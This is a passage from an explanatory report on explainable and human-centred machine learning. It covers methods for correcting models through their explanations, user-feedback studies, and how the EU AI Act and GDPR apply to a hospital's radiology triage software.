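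Tim Miller, whose survey of how people explain things influenced HCXAI, argues in *Explainable AI is dead, long live explainable AI!* (2023) that AI systems should stop recommending an answer and then defending it. He proposes *evaluative AI*, in which the person considers several options and the system gives evidence for and against each one. A radiologist who suspected a hemorrhage could ask what in the scan supports that and what counts against it, and then do the same for a calcium deposit. The system would give no verdict to accept or reject, so the radiologist would have to compare the evidence.

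Experiments with similar ideas have had mixed results. In Palod and colleagues' study, two-sided arguments did best. Bansal and colleagues highlighted evidence for each of the AI's top two choices, but found no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence. Neither study fully tested Miller's proposal, because participants still saw the AI's answer.

Evaluative AI also requires more effort, which people often avoid, and it does not remove the need for trust. The software would still select the evidence, and it could leave out the decisive sign or present a weak point persuasively. A radiologist with twenty scans waiting could not weigh the evidence for every possible order, so the hospital would still need a ranking. The method is better suited to a single difficult diagnosis, or to the committee that decides what the software should count as urgent.

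## Using explanations to correct a model

When an explanation helps a radiologist catch a mistake, the radiologist can correct that scan's ranking, but the model will rank the next similar scan just as badly. If the radiologist could correct the explanation, and the correction changed the model, the mistake might not recur. HCXAI and HCML overlap here, because the explanation shows a person what to fix and the person's correction is used to train the model. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reports that static explanations, which don't allow such corrections, still predominate, although researchers are increasingly exploring interactive ones.

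### Explanatory debugging

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants software to sort her email. Messages from her colleague Bob belong in the sports folder if they mention hockey and in the project folder if they concern work. If she moves one of Bob's hockey messages to the sports folder, the software may learn that everything from Bob is about sports. More examples would fix this, but the hockey season may be over before she has enough. Telling the software which words matter would be quicker.

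In explanatory debugging, the software explains each prediction and the user corrects the model by editing the explanation. Kulesza and colleagues want explanations to describe the model truthfully and completely without overwhelming the user. They also want the software to honor every correction, immediately show even its small effects, and let the user undo it.

Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. A session works as follows:

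1. The user opens a message and sees the predicted folder and the model's confidence.
2. A word cloud shows which words in the message pointed to which folder, and a chart shows how many messages each folder holds.
3. Another panel lists every word the model uses, with one bar per folder. The user can add a word, remove one, or drag a bar up or down.
4. The software recalculates all its predictions and marks the ones that changed.

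This works because the model is simple. It estimates the probability of each word $w$ in each folder $c$ by counting:

$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{F_{wc} + p_{wc}}{\sum_v F_{vc} + \sum_v p_{vc}}$$

Here $F_{wc}$ is how often the word occurs in the folder's messages, and the sums run over all the words the model uses. The term $p_{wc}$ adds imaginary occurrences, normally one per word, so that a word the folder lacks does not get a probability of zero. To choose a folder, the model multiplies together the probabilities of the words in a message and the folder's share of all messages.

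Suppose the model uses ten words, which together occur 90 times in each folder. "Stanley", as in hockey's Stanley Cup, occurs three times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. Its probability is (3 + 1)/(90 + 10) = 0.04 for hockey and (0 + 1)/(90 + 10) = 0.01 for baseball, so the word favors hockey by four to one. If the user drags the word's hockey bar in the explanation up until $p_{wc}$ is 21, the model's probability for hockey becomes (3 + 21)/(90 + 30) = 0.20, and the word favors hockey by twenty to one.

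Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The software started with ten labeled messages and 1,185 unlabeled ones, and participants had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible. One group used the full program, while the other could only label messages and saw no explanations. Accuracy is given as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the software puts messages in a folder where they don't belong or misses ones that do.

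| | Labels only | Explanations and corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37 | 40 |
| Messages labeled, on average | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with the words the software used | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with every word in the labeled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the model, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

Explanatory debugging improved the F1 score about twice as much per action as labeling alone when the models were limited to the words the software used. But when Kulesza and colleagues retrained the models on every word in the labeled messages, the group that only labeled did better, because it had labeled almost four times as many messages. Labeling may therefore be better where it is quick and examples are plentiful.

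The third row of the table probably overstates the benefit of explanations. The software for the labels-only group used just ten words at a time, whereas the other group added and removed words until it had about 36 on average. That group also had both explanations and a way to correct them, while the labels-only group had neither, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped.

Participants who saw explanations learned a lot about the words, which they could edit, but little about the effect of folder size. They scored 1.8 out of 8 on the questions about folder size, even though the chart was on the screen.

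### A penalty for the wrong reasons

A radiologist cannot edit a scan classifier this way, because its inputs are pixels and its parameters have no obvious meaning. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced a method that only requires someone to mark the image.

Suppose the hospital's portable scanner prints the word "PORTABLE" in the corner of every image. Most urgent patients in the old records were scanned on that machine, so the model has learned to raise the urgency score when it detects the letters. A radiologist notices that the explanation highlights the corner, draws a box around the letters and marks the box as irrelevant. The developer then retrains the model to minimize this loss:

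$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{size}}$$

The three parts are:

$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log q_{nk}, \qquad L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial \log q_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}\Big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{size}} = \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

Here $x_{nd}$ is the brightness of pixel $d$ in scan $n$, $k$ is the class ("urgent" or "not urgent"), and the $\theta_i$ are the model's parameters.

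**Right answers.** The model gives scan $n$ a probability $q_{nk}$ of belonging to class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. An urgent scan adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives it a 0.9 probability of being urgent, and 2.30 if the model gives it 0.1.

**Right reasons.** The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 for every pixel inside the radiologist's box and 0 elsewhere. The explanation is the derivative, called an input gradient, which measures how much the logarithms of the model's probabilities would change if pixel $d$ became slightly brighter. Squaring it makes increases and decreases count equally. The penalty therefore applies only to the model's sensitivity to the letters, and $\lambda_1$ sets the size of the penalty.

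The last term penalizes large parameters, which is a standard way to discourage a model from fitting accidental details of its training data. The coefficient $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A model with only two inputs, the brightness of a spot in the brain and the brightness of the letters, illustrates the penalty. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability $p$ that the case is urgent. For the letters, the derivative in the second term is $w(1-2p)$, where $w$ is their weight. If $w$ is 2 and $p$ is 0.9, the derivative is −1.6 and the penalty is 2.56 times $\lambda_1$. If $w$ falls to zero, so does the penalty, and the model can then keep the first term low only by relying on the spot.

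Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. They put a gray square in a corner of each image. Its shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the model was right on 99.6 percent of the training images but only 55 percent of the test images. When the researchers masked the squares, test accuracy returned to about 96 percent, the level for ordinary digits. The test favored the method because the researchers had placed the squares themselves and knew exactly where to put the masks.

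Accuracy on held-back scans can't be used to choose $\lambda_1$, because those scans have the same letters in the corner. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

The radiologist might not have to mark every scan. In an experiment with small colored images, masks on about 5 percent of the images were enough to make the model switch to another rule. When every step of training included masked images, 50 masks were enough.

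If nobody knows which reasons are wrong, the developer can train one model, mask whatever it was most sensitive to, train a second model, and repeat. An expert then chooses among models that are accurate for different reasons. On the digits, one repetition removed the dependence on the gray squares.

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) lists the penalty among several methods of explanatory interactive learning, which trains a model on users' corrections to its explanations.

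### When the explanation or the expert is wrong

The penalty changes the explanation directly, and it changes the model's behavior only through the explanation. If the explanation is unfaithful, training can remove the highlighting from the corner while the model still uses the letters. The radiologist would then see a reassuring picture and stop looking for the fault.

Input gradients describe only the effect of small changes, though Ross and colleagues call them "necessarily faithful" to the model. Suppose the model adds a fixed amount to the urgency score whenever the corner is above half its maximum brightness. Printed letters are far brighter than that, so making them slightly brighter or darker doesn't change the score. The gradient and the penalty are both zero, even though erasing the letters would lower the score. A developer should therefore erase them and run the model again before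 concluding that the correction worked.

Another method, which relies less on the gradient, comes from Teso and Kersting and is described in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020). A user marks part of an explanation as irrelevant, and the software creates extra training examples that differ only in that part. For the hospital, these would be copies of each scan with the letters erased or added and the urgency label unchanged. Ross and colleagues point out a drawback, which is that someone has to work out how to alter the input sensibly. Printed letters are easy to erase, but the faint grain that a portable scanner may leave across the whole image is not. A box in the corner would not cover the grain either, so the model could stop using the letters and use the grain instead.

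The expert can also be wrong. If the radiologist's box covers part of the skull where blood sometimes collects, the penalty trains the model to overlook that blood. Ross and colleagues expected imprecise masks, so their method penalizes the use of the marked pixels instead of deleting them. The model can therefore still use a marked region if doing so improves its answers enough to outweigh the penalty.

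The model's accuracy on their colored images depended strongly on the advice it was given. Either of two rules could classify the images correctly, one based on the corners and the other on the top row. With masks on everything except the corners, the model reached 95 percent accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Masks on the corners ruled out a valid clue, and the model was less accurate than with no masks until it had enough data to learn the top-row rule.

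Sometimes an expert knows what is wrong but cannot express it as a mask. Ross and colleagues cite a model for pneumonia patients that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthma patients in the records had received better care. Marking asthma as irrelevant would stop the model from lowering its risk estimate for these patients, but would also discourage it from raising the estimate. Ross and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method could let experts specify whether an input should raise or lower the prediction.

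### Explanations with and without feedback

Kulesza and colleagues' experiment could not separate the effect of explanations from the effect of being able to give feedback. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, varied the two independently. In each of two experiments, 180 people reviewed how a model sorted 20 hockey and baseball emails, as if deciding whether to use the model for their boss's inbox. Half saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. Some participants could give no feedback, some could confirm or correct the label, and others could name three words that should matter. The model was about 76 percent accurate in the first experiment and 94 percent in the second.

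With the weaker model, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while being able to give feedback had the opposite effect. The least satisfying design was therefore an explanation with no way to give feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected explanations to be especially frustrating for people who could not give feedback, but they found no significant interaction between the two. Explanations seem to have frustrated people mainly by showing how poor the model was. The drop in trust could be a good result, because people should trust a model less if it is wrong a quarter of the time.

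With the better model, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration. But people who had to name important words without seeing which words the model relied on trusted it less than people who could neither see explanations nor give feedback.

The model did not change during the experiments. Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback afterward to see what it was worth:

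| Model | Accuracy before | After label feedback | After word feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Better | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

Feedback on twenty emails clearly improved the weaker model, and naming words helped more than correcting labels. Explanations made almost no difference to the quality of the feedback, since accuracy afterwards was within 0.2 percentage points whether or not participants had seen them. This suggests that EluciDebug's advantage may have come largely from letting people correct words rather than from explaining the predictions. However, EluciDebug's users could see the result of each correction and respond to it, while these participants gave all their feedback to a model that didn't change. Explanations may be more useful when people can give feedback over several rounds.

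Explanations can also make feedback worse by influencing the person who gives it. Ghai and colleagues studied this in active learning, where the software chooses which examples a person labels. Participants judged whether people in census records earned more than $80,000 a year. One group saw only the record, a second also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw both plus a chart of the factors behind the prediction. The explanations helped people adjust their trust to the model's quality and prompted richer feedback. But they also made the task more mentally demanding and drew people's judgments toward the model's.

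That last effect is a particular problem in active learning, because the software in this study chose the examples on which the model was least certain. If a radiologist labels a doubtful scan as urgent because the explanation sounds sensible, the model is then trained on its own guess. Asking for the label before showing the explanation would reduce this risk, but the radiologist would lose any help the explanation could give.

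### Better models or a feeling of control?

People are poor judges of whether their feedback has worked. In a study by Smith-Renner and colleagues, almost half of the participants who gave the weaker model no feedback still expected it to improve. One wrote that it would "take what it did wrong, learn from it," although the model had received no information about its errors.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated the experience of giving feedback from its effect by using systems that never changed and were always 80 percent accurate. In the first experiment, 107 people checked whether software had found the faces in 90 photographs. Some only said whether each result was right, while others also corrected the boxes around the faces. The researchers told half of the participants that the system was learning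 from their answers, and a 45-second pause between rounds made this more believable.

Telling participants that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected the boxes thought that the system had changed more for the worse than people who only judged the results did. Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that correcting errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, perhaps because the work made errors more memorable. Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion, since trust and estimated accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of feedback. An earlier version of the study had found both effects.

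The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used software that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and showed the five words behind each choice. Giving feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. In both, participants came to think the software was getting more accurate, whereas participants in the first experiment had thought it was getting worse. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that choosing important words is partly a matter of opinion, so it feels more like shaping a system than correcting its mistakes. But these experiments also differed from the first in their material and in whether they explained the predictions. People who gave no feedback also thought the software was improving, so a feeling of control cannot be the only cause.

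A model can also improve without its users trusting it more. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) asked 74 doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers to improve a model that predicts diabetes. All of them saw explanations of the model and its training data. Half edited the data themselves by choosing which measurements to include and setting upper and lower limits for each. The others chose which automatic corrections to apply for problems such as unbalanced data.

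After up to ten minutes of work, 84 percent of those who edited the data had raised the model's accuracy, compared with 67 percent of those who used automatic corrections. Trust did not change significantly in either group, and people whose models were more accurate did not trust them significantly more. Some worried about having so much control, and one participant said of changing medical data, "Incorrect changes can be too risky."

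Such editing can raise accuracy without improving the model. Setting narrow limits on blood pressure, for example, removes unusual patients from the data. If the test data pass through the same limits, the model scores better because the test is easier. Bhattacharya and colleagues do not specify in their main account which patients they used to measure accuracy, but they warn that editing by experts could cause overfitting or introduce bias. They recommend that an expert's colleagues approve changes and that the software keep earlier versions to return to.

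Feedback can therefore improve a model, especially a weak one, but users' impressions don't reliably show whether it has. The hospital could set aside scans that nobody may edit, including some from another hospital whose scanners print no letters, and compare the model's errors on them before and after each correction. Colleagues' approval also matters, because one radiologist's correction changes the list for everyone on the next shift.

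### Correcting a language model's reasons

Editing an explanation in EluciDebug changes the model because the explanation displays numbers that the model uses. A language model's written reasons are more text from the same model, with no guaranteed connection to its answer. Like the *Frogger* rationales, they can be plausible without being faithful.

Suppose a language model reads a summary of each case and replies "urgent" or "not urgent", followed by a reason. For one patient it writes "urgent, because the scan came from the portable machine." The radiologist agrees that the case is urgent but changes the reason to "because the scan shows bleeding." If this happens in a chat, the correction becomes part of the text the model works from, so it may affect later answers in that conversation. The model's parameters stay the same, so a colleague who starts a new conversation will get the uncorrected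 model.

The developer could go further and train the model on the corrected reply. For a case summary $x$, the probability of producing an answer $a$ and then a reason $r$ is:

$$P(a, r \mid x) = P(a \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, a)$$

The correction changes only the target for the second factor. The target for the first is still "urgent", which the model already produced, and nothing in the training penalizes it for relying on the scanner. Both factors depend on the same parameters, so the correction might change how the model reaches its answers, but it doesn't have to. The model may learn only to write the approved reason, which would make the fault harder to notice.

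If the model writes its reason first, the answer can depend on it:

$$P(r, a \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

A corrected reason then has a better chance of changing the answer. But the input still includes the case summary, which mentions the portable scanner, and the model may rely on that and give the written reason little weight. The developer can test this by changing the written reason to see whether the answer changes to match, and by deleting the scanner from the summary to see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't.

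To correct the answers themselves, the developer could train the model, as with the altered scans, on pairs of summaries that differ only in the type of scanner and have the same correct answer. The radiologist's edit would still show the developer which pairs to write.

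## General requirements and local needs

When the radiologists at one hospital correct their model, that hospital no longer has the same software as the others that bought it. HCML and HCXAI researchers would mostly welcome this, because they start from a particular setting and the people in it. This difference creates a problem for trustworthy AI, because regulators cannot study every radiology department at length and need requirements that an assessor can check in the same way for many systems.

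Ferrario describes emergency-department software that changed during an outbreak and that its vendor had sold to twelve healthcare institutions. If an assessor approves the copy at one institution, the approval helps the other eleven only if their copies count as the same system. Ferrario argues that the EU AI Act has no test of its own for this and mostly leaves the question to the rules for each sector. Under Ferrario's proposed test, two copies are the same at a given time if they do the same job, carry the same commitments and meet them equally well. Copies with identical code at two hospitals could still fail this test, for example if one hospital treats older patients and the software is less accurate for them.

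### What EU law requires

The AI Act calls the vendor a provider and the hospital a deployer. Most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, and three of its articles are most relevant here.

Under Article 13, providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and the arrangements for human oversight. The instructions must describe how the system can help explain its output only "where applicable", and its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". They go to the hospital, and the article gives patients no right to them.

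Under Article 14, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output automatically. General warnings have not reliably reduced this overreliance.

Article 86 gives affected persons the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right fits Ehsan and Riedl's view that people need an account of the humans and software together, because the explanation must cover the decision and not only the model. However, the right applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and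 only where no other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc argues that it may have limited practical effect alongside the older right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that older right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked. The Court held that customers are entitled to an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

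The ruling therefore requires an explanation that is both faithful and understandable. The company could not comply by giving a convincing reason it had never applied, or by printing out the formula, which the customer could not follow.

### What applies in December 2026

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they fall under product-safety law, such as medical devices.

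Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonized standard, one that the EU has officially recognized, can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonized standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management, or how a provider organizes its work. The others are still in development, so no harmonized standard yet specifies what counts as "sufficiently transparent" or how a vendor should show that radiologists can oversee a list.

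Standards writers will have to make some of these decisions. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected standards bodies to significantly influence everyday judgments about acceptable risk, which is one reason they wanted affected people to have a say in those judgments.

It is less clear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, told consumers in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) that they would have this right from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers kept that date when they amended the Act, but they postponed the section that determines which systems are high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The amended text doesn't settle the question, so a patient could argue that the right already exists, and a hospital could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027.

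One relevant duty applies now, but lawmakers have weakened it. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July they have only had to take measures to support this knowledge, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that lawmakers have only bought time. Someone who thinks the Act demands too little could make the same complaint about the delay, since most of the high-risk duties remain but patients must wait longer for the protection those duties provide.

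### Do these duties cover the radiologists' list?

The hospital Ehsan and Riedl describe is American, so suppose a public hospital in Vienna buys the same software. Some of the duties would cover it more fully than others.

| Duty | Whom it helps | Does it cover the list? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13, instructions | The hospital | Very probably, because the software is a medical device | August 2028, or December 2027 if the list counts as emergency triage |
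| Article 14, oversight | The radiologists | Very probably, for the same reason | The same dates |
| Article 86, explanation | The patient | Only if the list counts as emergency triage | August 2026 on paper, but disputable until December 2027 |
| GDPR right of access, as in C-203/22 | The patient | Only if the software in effect makes the decision | Now |

Software that looks for signs of disease in scans is a medical device under EU law. It normally needs an outside assessment before sale, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. A vendor might try to avoid this classification by presenting the software as a way to save time, because the amended Act no longer treats software used only for efficiency or convenience as a safety component. This should not work if the software is itself the medical device. The exception also doesn't apply to software whose failure would endanger health, for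 example by missing a hemorrhage.

The patient's right to an explanation depends on different wording, the entry in Annex III for "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". This clearly describes software that sorts patients as they arrive at an emergency department. The radiologists' list sorts scans, and only some of them come from emergency patients, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it is included. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, gives guidance on such questions. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) that emergency triage tools that are medical devices are subject to both medical-device law and the AI Act.

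The GDPR right has another gap, because the Court's ruling concerned decisions made by automated means alone. A patient can argue that the software decides if radiologists almost always follow the list, but if they often change the order, the hospital can argue that people decide. Better oversight could therefore weaken the patient's claim to an explanation. Article 86 would close the gap, because it also covers decisions people make based on a system's output. But if the list does not count as emergency triage, a patient whose radiologists oversee it well may have neither right.

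The hospital may also buy a system that is exempt from the high-risk duties. Under the amended Act, these duties do not apply to a system already on the market on the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. If the vendor sells a single copy in July 2028, it can keep selling the same design without meeting Articles 13 and 14. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, and these probably include software for a public hospital.

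This exemption could discourage the corrections that HCML researchers want. A vendor that retrains its model whenever radiologists find a fault risks making a significant change and losing the exemption, which it would keep by leaving the fault alone. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether retraining counts as a change of design.

The EU may also reduce the duties for medical devices. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide where existing product law gives equal protection, and it can then limit duties under the AI Act, including those in Articles 13 and 14. Lawmakers have already moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and left most of the requirements to machinery law. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned that reforming medical-device law could take medical devices out too. Its members earn money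 from testing, but the change for machinery makes the warning credible.

### A complete file that helps nobody on the night shift

Suppose the duties do apply, and the vendor prepares a file for the assessor. The vendor tested the software on 500 emergencies, 50 from each of ten hospitals, and the software put 475 of them among the first five cases on the list. The file correctly gives a success rate of 95 percent. But the software succeeded for only 35 of the 50 emergencies at the one hospital that uses portable scanners, compared with 440 of 450 at the other nine.

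$$\frac{440 + 35}{450 + 50} = 95\%, \qquad \frac{440}{450} \approx 98\%, \qquad \frac{35}{50} = 70\%$$

The rest of the file can be accurate and equally unhelpful to the hospital with portable scanners.

| Subject | What the assessor confirms | What happens on the night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The software finds 95 percent of emergencies | It finds 70 percent at this hospital |
| Explanation | Every score comes with a highlighted scan | The highlighting does not show why case 15 ranks above case 14 |
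| Override | A radiologist can move any case with one click | The only radiologist has twenty scans waiting and moves none of them |
| Automation bias | The manual contains a warning | The radiologist read it once, a year ago |

A patient who asks why they waited four hours might receive a letter saying that software helped put the scans in order and that a radiologist made the final decision. The letter is clear and mentions the software's role, but it doesn't help the patient understand or contest the decision. A useful answer might be that the software looks for bleeding, that the patient had a different condition, and that the hospital had set no limit on how long unflagged patients could wait.

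In the Act's defense, this file is arguably defective, because Article 13 requires the vendor to mention foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy, and the type of scanner is one. But the assessor can enforce that requirement only if somebody has thought to compare the scanners. The radiologists who moved cases down the list with the note "portable scanner, no injury" had the relevant knowledge, but nothing in the file would have led the assessor to them.

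### Why general rules are still needed

Dropping general rules would most harm the people whom designers do not consult. In most of the participatory projects described earlier, the participants were users or likely users. A team that carefully designs the list for its radiologists may never meet the patient at the bottom of it. That patient also cannot negotiate with the vendor or choose another list, and usually cannot find out that the list exists.

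BEUC, a federation of European consumer organizations, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that everyone should have a right to an explanation of AI decisions that affect them individually. It points out that people who don't know why an AI decision went against them cannot challenge it if it is unfair or mistaken, and that companies then face too little scrutiny. Such a right does not depend on whether a hospital is well run or a developer is curious about patients.

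A system's documentation may also help patients indirectly. Under the amended Act, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as an anti-discrimination authority, can obtain it through the market regulator when they need it for their work. If patients from one district complain of long waits, such a body could compare the vendor's figures with the hospital's records, and no patient would have to understand the documentation. But this depends on somebody complaining first and on the figures being detailed enough to reveal the problem.

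General rules conflict less with local knowledge when they specify a question and let each hospital find its own answer. A regulator could require every hospital to test the list on its last 50 emergencies and publish the result. The same requirement would apply everywhere, and it would reveal the problem with the portable scanners. If the list succeeded in 35 of 50 emergencies, its true success rate at that hospital would probably be between about 56 and 81 percent, which is imprecise but clearly worse than 95 percent. A small hospital that sees five such emergencies a year would learn much less.

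The Act already requires public bodies and some other deployers to do something similar, by assessing the effects on people's fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. The EU's AI Office is to supply a questionnaire, and deployers may reuse parts of an assessment made under data protection law. This saves work and makes the answers easier to compare, but a hospital could complete the questionnaire without anyone visiting its radiology department.

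### Disclosure against privacy and security

A good explanation for one patient can reveal another patient's condition. A patient who asks why their scan was delayed for four hours is usually asking why other patients went first. "A man with a brain hemorrhage arrived at ten past two" would answer the question, but in a small town it might also identify the man.

The Court faced a related conflict in C-203/22, where a company may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The Court ruled that the company must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This procedure suits a single dispute about credit, but a hospital could not go to court over every question in the waiting room. It would need a standard answer that describes the other patients only by category.

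Explanations can also leak information about the people whose data trained a model. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick found that some explanations help an attacker infer whether a person's record was in the training data. Explanations that use gradients were among the riskier kinds. If a hospital's model was trained on patient records, an attacker could learn that someone had been a patient there.

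Fairness checks create the same difficulty. To find out whether one ethnic group waits longer than another, the hospital needs to know its patients' ethnicity, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. A new Article 4a allows providers and deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would not work. They must not let other parties access the data, and they must delete it when they have corrected the bias or when its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

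These safeguards protect patients, but they make the check harder to verify. On a strict reading, the hospital could not send the data to the vendor, which alone can repair the model. An auditor who returned a year later could not repeat the original test, because the hospital would have deleted the data. The auditor would have to rely on the hospital's report.

Security limits disclosure too. If a detailed explanation revealed that the words "possible stroke" in a doctor's request raise the score, a radiologist could more easily spot cases that rank too high because of a careless phrase. But if this effect became widely known, doctors who wanted quick results would start using the phrase, and the score would become less informative. Article 13 reduces this risk by directing the instructions to deployers rather than the public. However, the doctors who request scans work for the deployer,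 in this case the hospital, which would still have to decide which staff may see the instructions.

### Labels and outside audits

A certification label can spare people from having to understand an AI system's documentation. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Labels significantly increased trust in AI and willingness to use it in both low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios, with a stronger effect in high-stakes ones. The interviews suggested that labels could ease concerns about data, such as privacy, but were less suited to concerns about model performance.

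The participants' trust rose although the label did not enable them to judge the system themselves. Such trust can be reasonable. Most people who step into an elevator know nothing about its brakes and rely on the inspection. On Jacovi and colleagues' account, trust in a label is warranted if the certifier would have refused a worse system. The survey could not test this because it measured only people's response to a label. But the rise in trust gives vendors a reason to want a label even if the inspection behind it is weak.

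The exemption for older systems illustrates this problem. Medical devices in the EU carry the CE mark, by which the manufacturer declares that a product meets the rules that apply to it. After August 2028, a patient might see the same mark on two radiology products, although only one has met the AI Act's requirements as well as those for medical devices. The other might have met only the medical-device rules because its first copy went on sale a month before the deadline.

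Outside audits, which six US companies promised in 2026, are another form of assurance that does not require users to understand the system.

An auditor with access to a company's records could find problems that no user could see. But auditing a developer's internal controls would not reveal what happens when a hospital connects the developer's model to its portable scanners, so somebody would have to examine the hospital as well.

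### Rules for systems that perhaps nobody should build

An assessor reviewing a product's file usually asks whether the product meets the requirements. Chancellor's first practice is to ask whether machine learning is the right approach at all, which may lead to refusing the project.

The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine practices that the Act prohibits, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and some predictions of whether an individual will commit a crime. The last prohibition would probably cover Chancellor's example of software that predicts criminality from police photographs. The prohibitions also partly address Thomas Metzinger's complaint that the expert group had given up its red lines, since lawmakers later set several of their own.

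The ninth prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. It bans systems made for that purpose outright. A provider may still sell a general image generator that could foreseeably produce such material if it has adequate safeguards, so whether such a product is prohibited depends partly on how well it is built.

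Outside the nine practices, the Act mostly doesn't require anyone to ask whether an AI system is needed. Suppose scans pile up at a Vienna hospital because only one radiologist works at night. Even if the vendor's file were flawless, the assessor would have no reason to ask whether the hospital should hire a second radiologist instead. Article 14 lets the person overseeing the software decide not to use it "in any particular situation", but that person is the overworked radiologist, who did not choose to buy it.

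There is a good reason to keep this question out of product law. Assessors would otherwise have to decide whether every hospital needed every product, and officials far from a hospital are badly placed to make that judgment. They might also block software that patients and staff want. The hospital can refuse the list without any help from the law, but the manager who decides also has to meet the department's deadlines and may find software cheaper than another salary. A rule could at least require the hospital to publish the alternatives it considered and its reasons for rejecting them, so that patients and staff could dispute the purchase before the software starts ranking scans.
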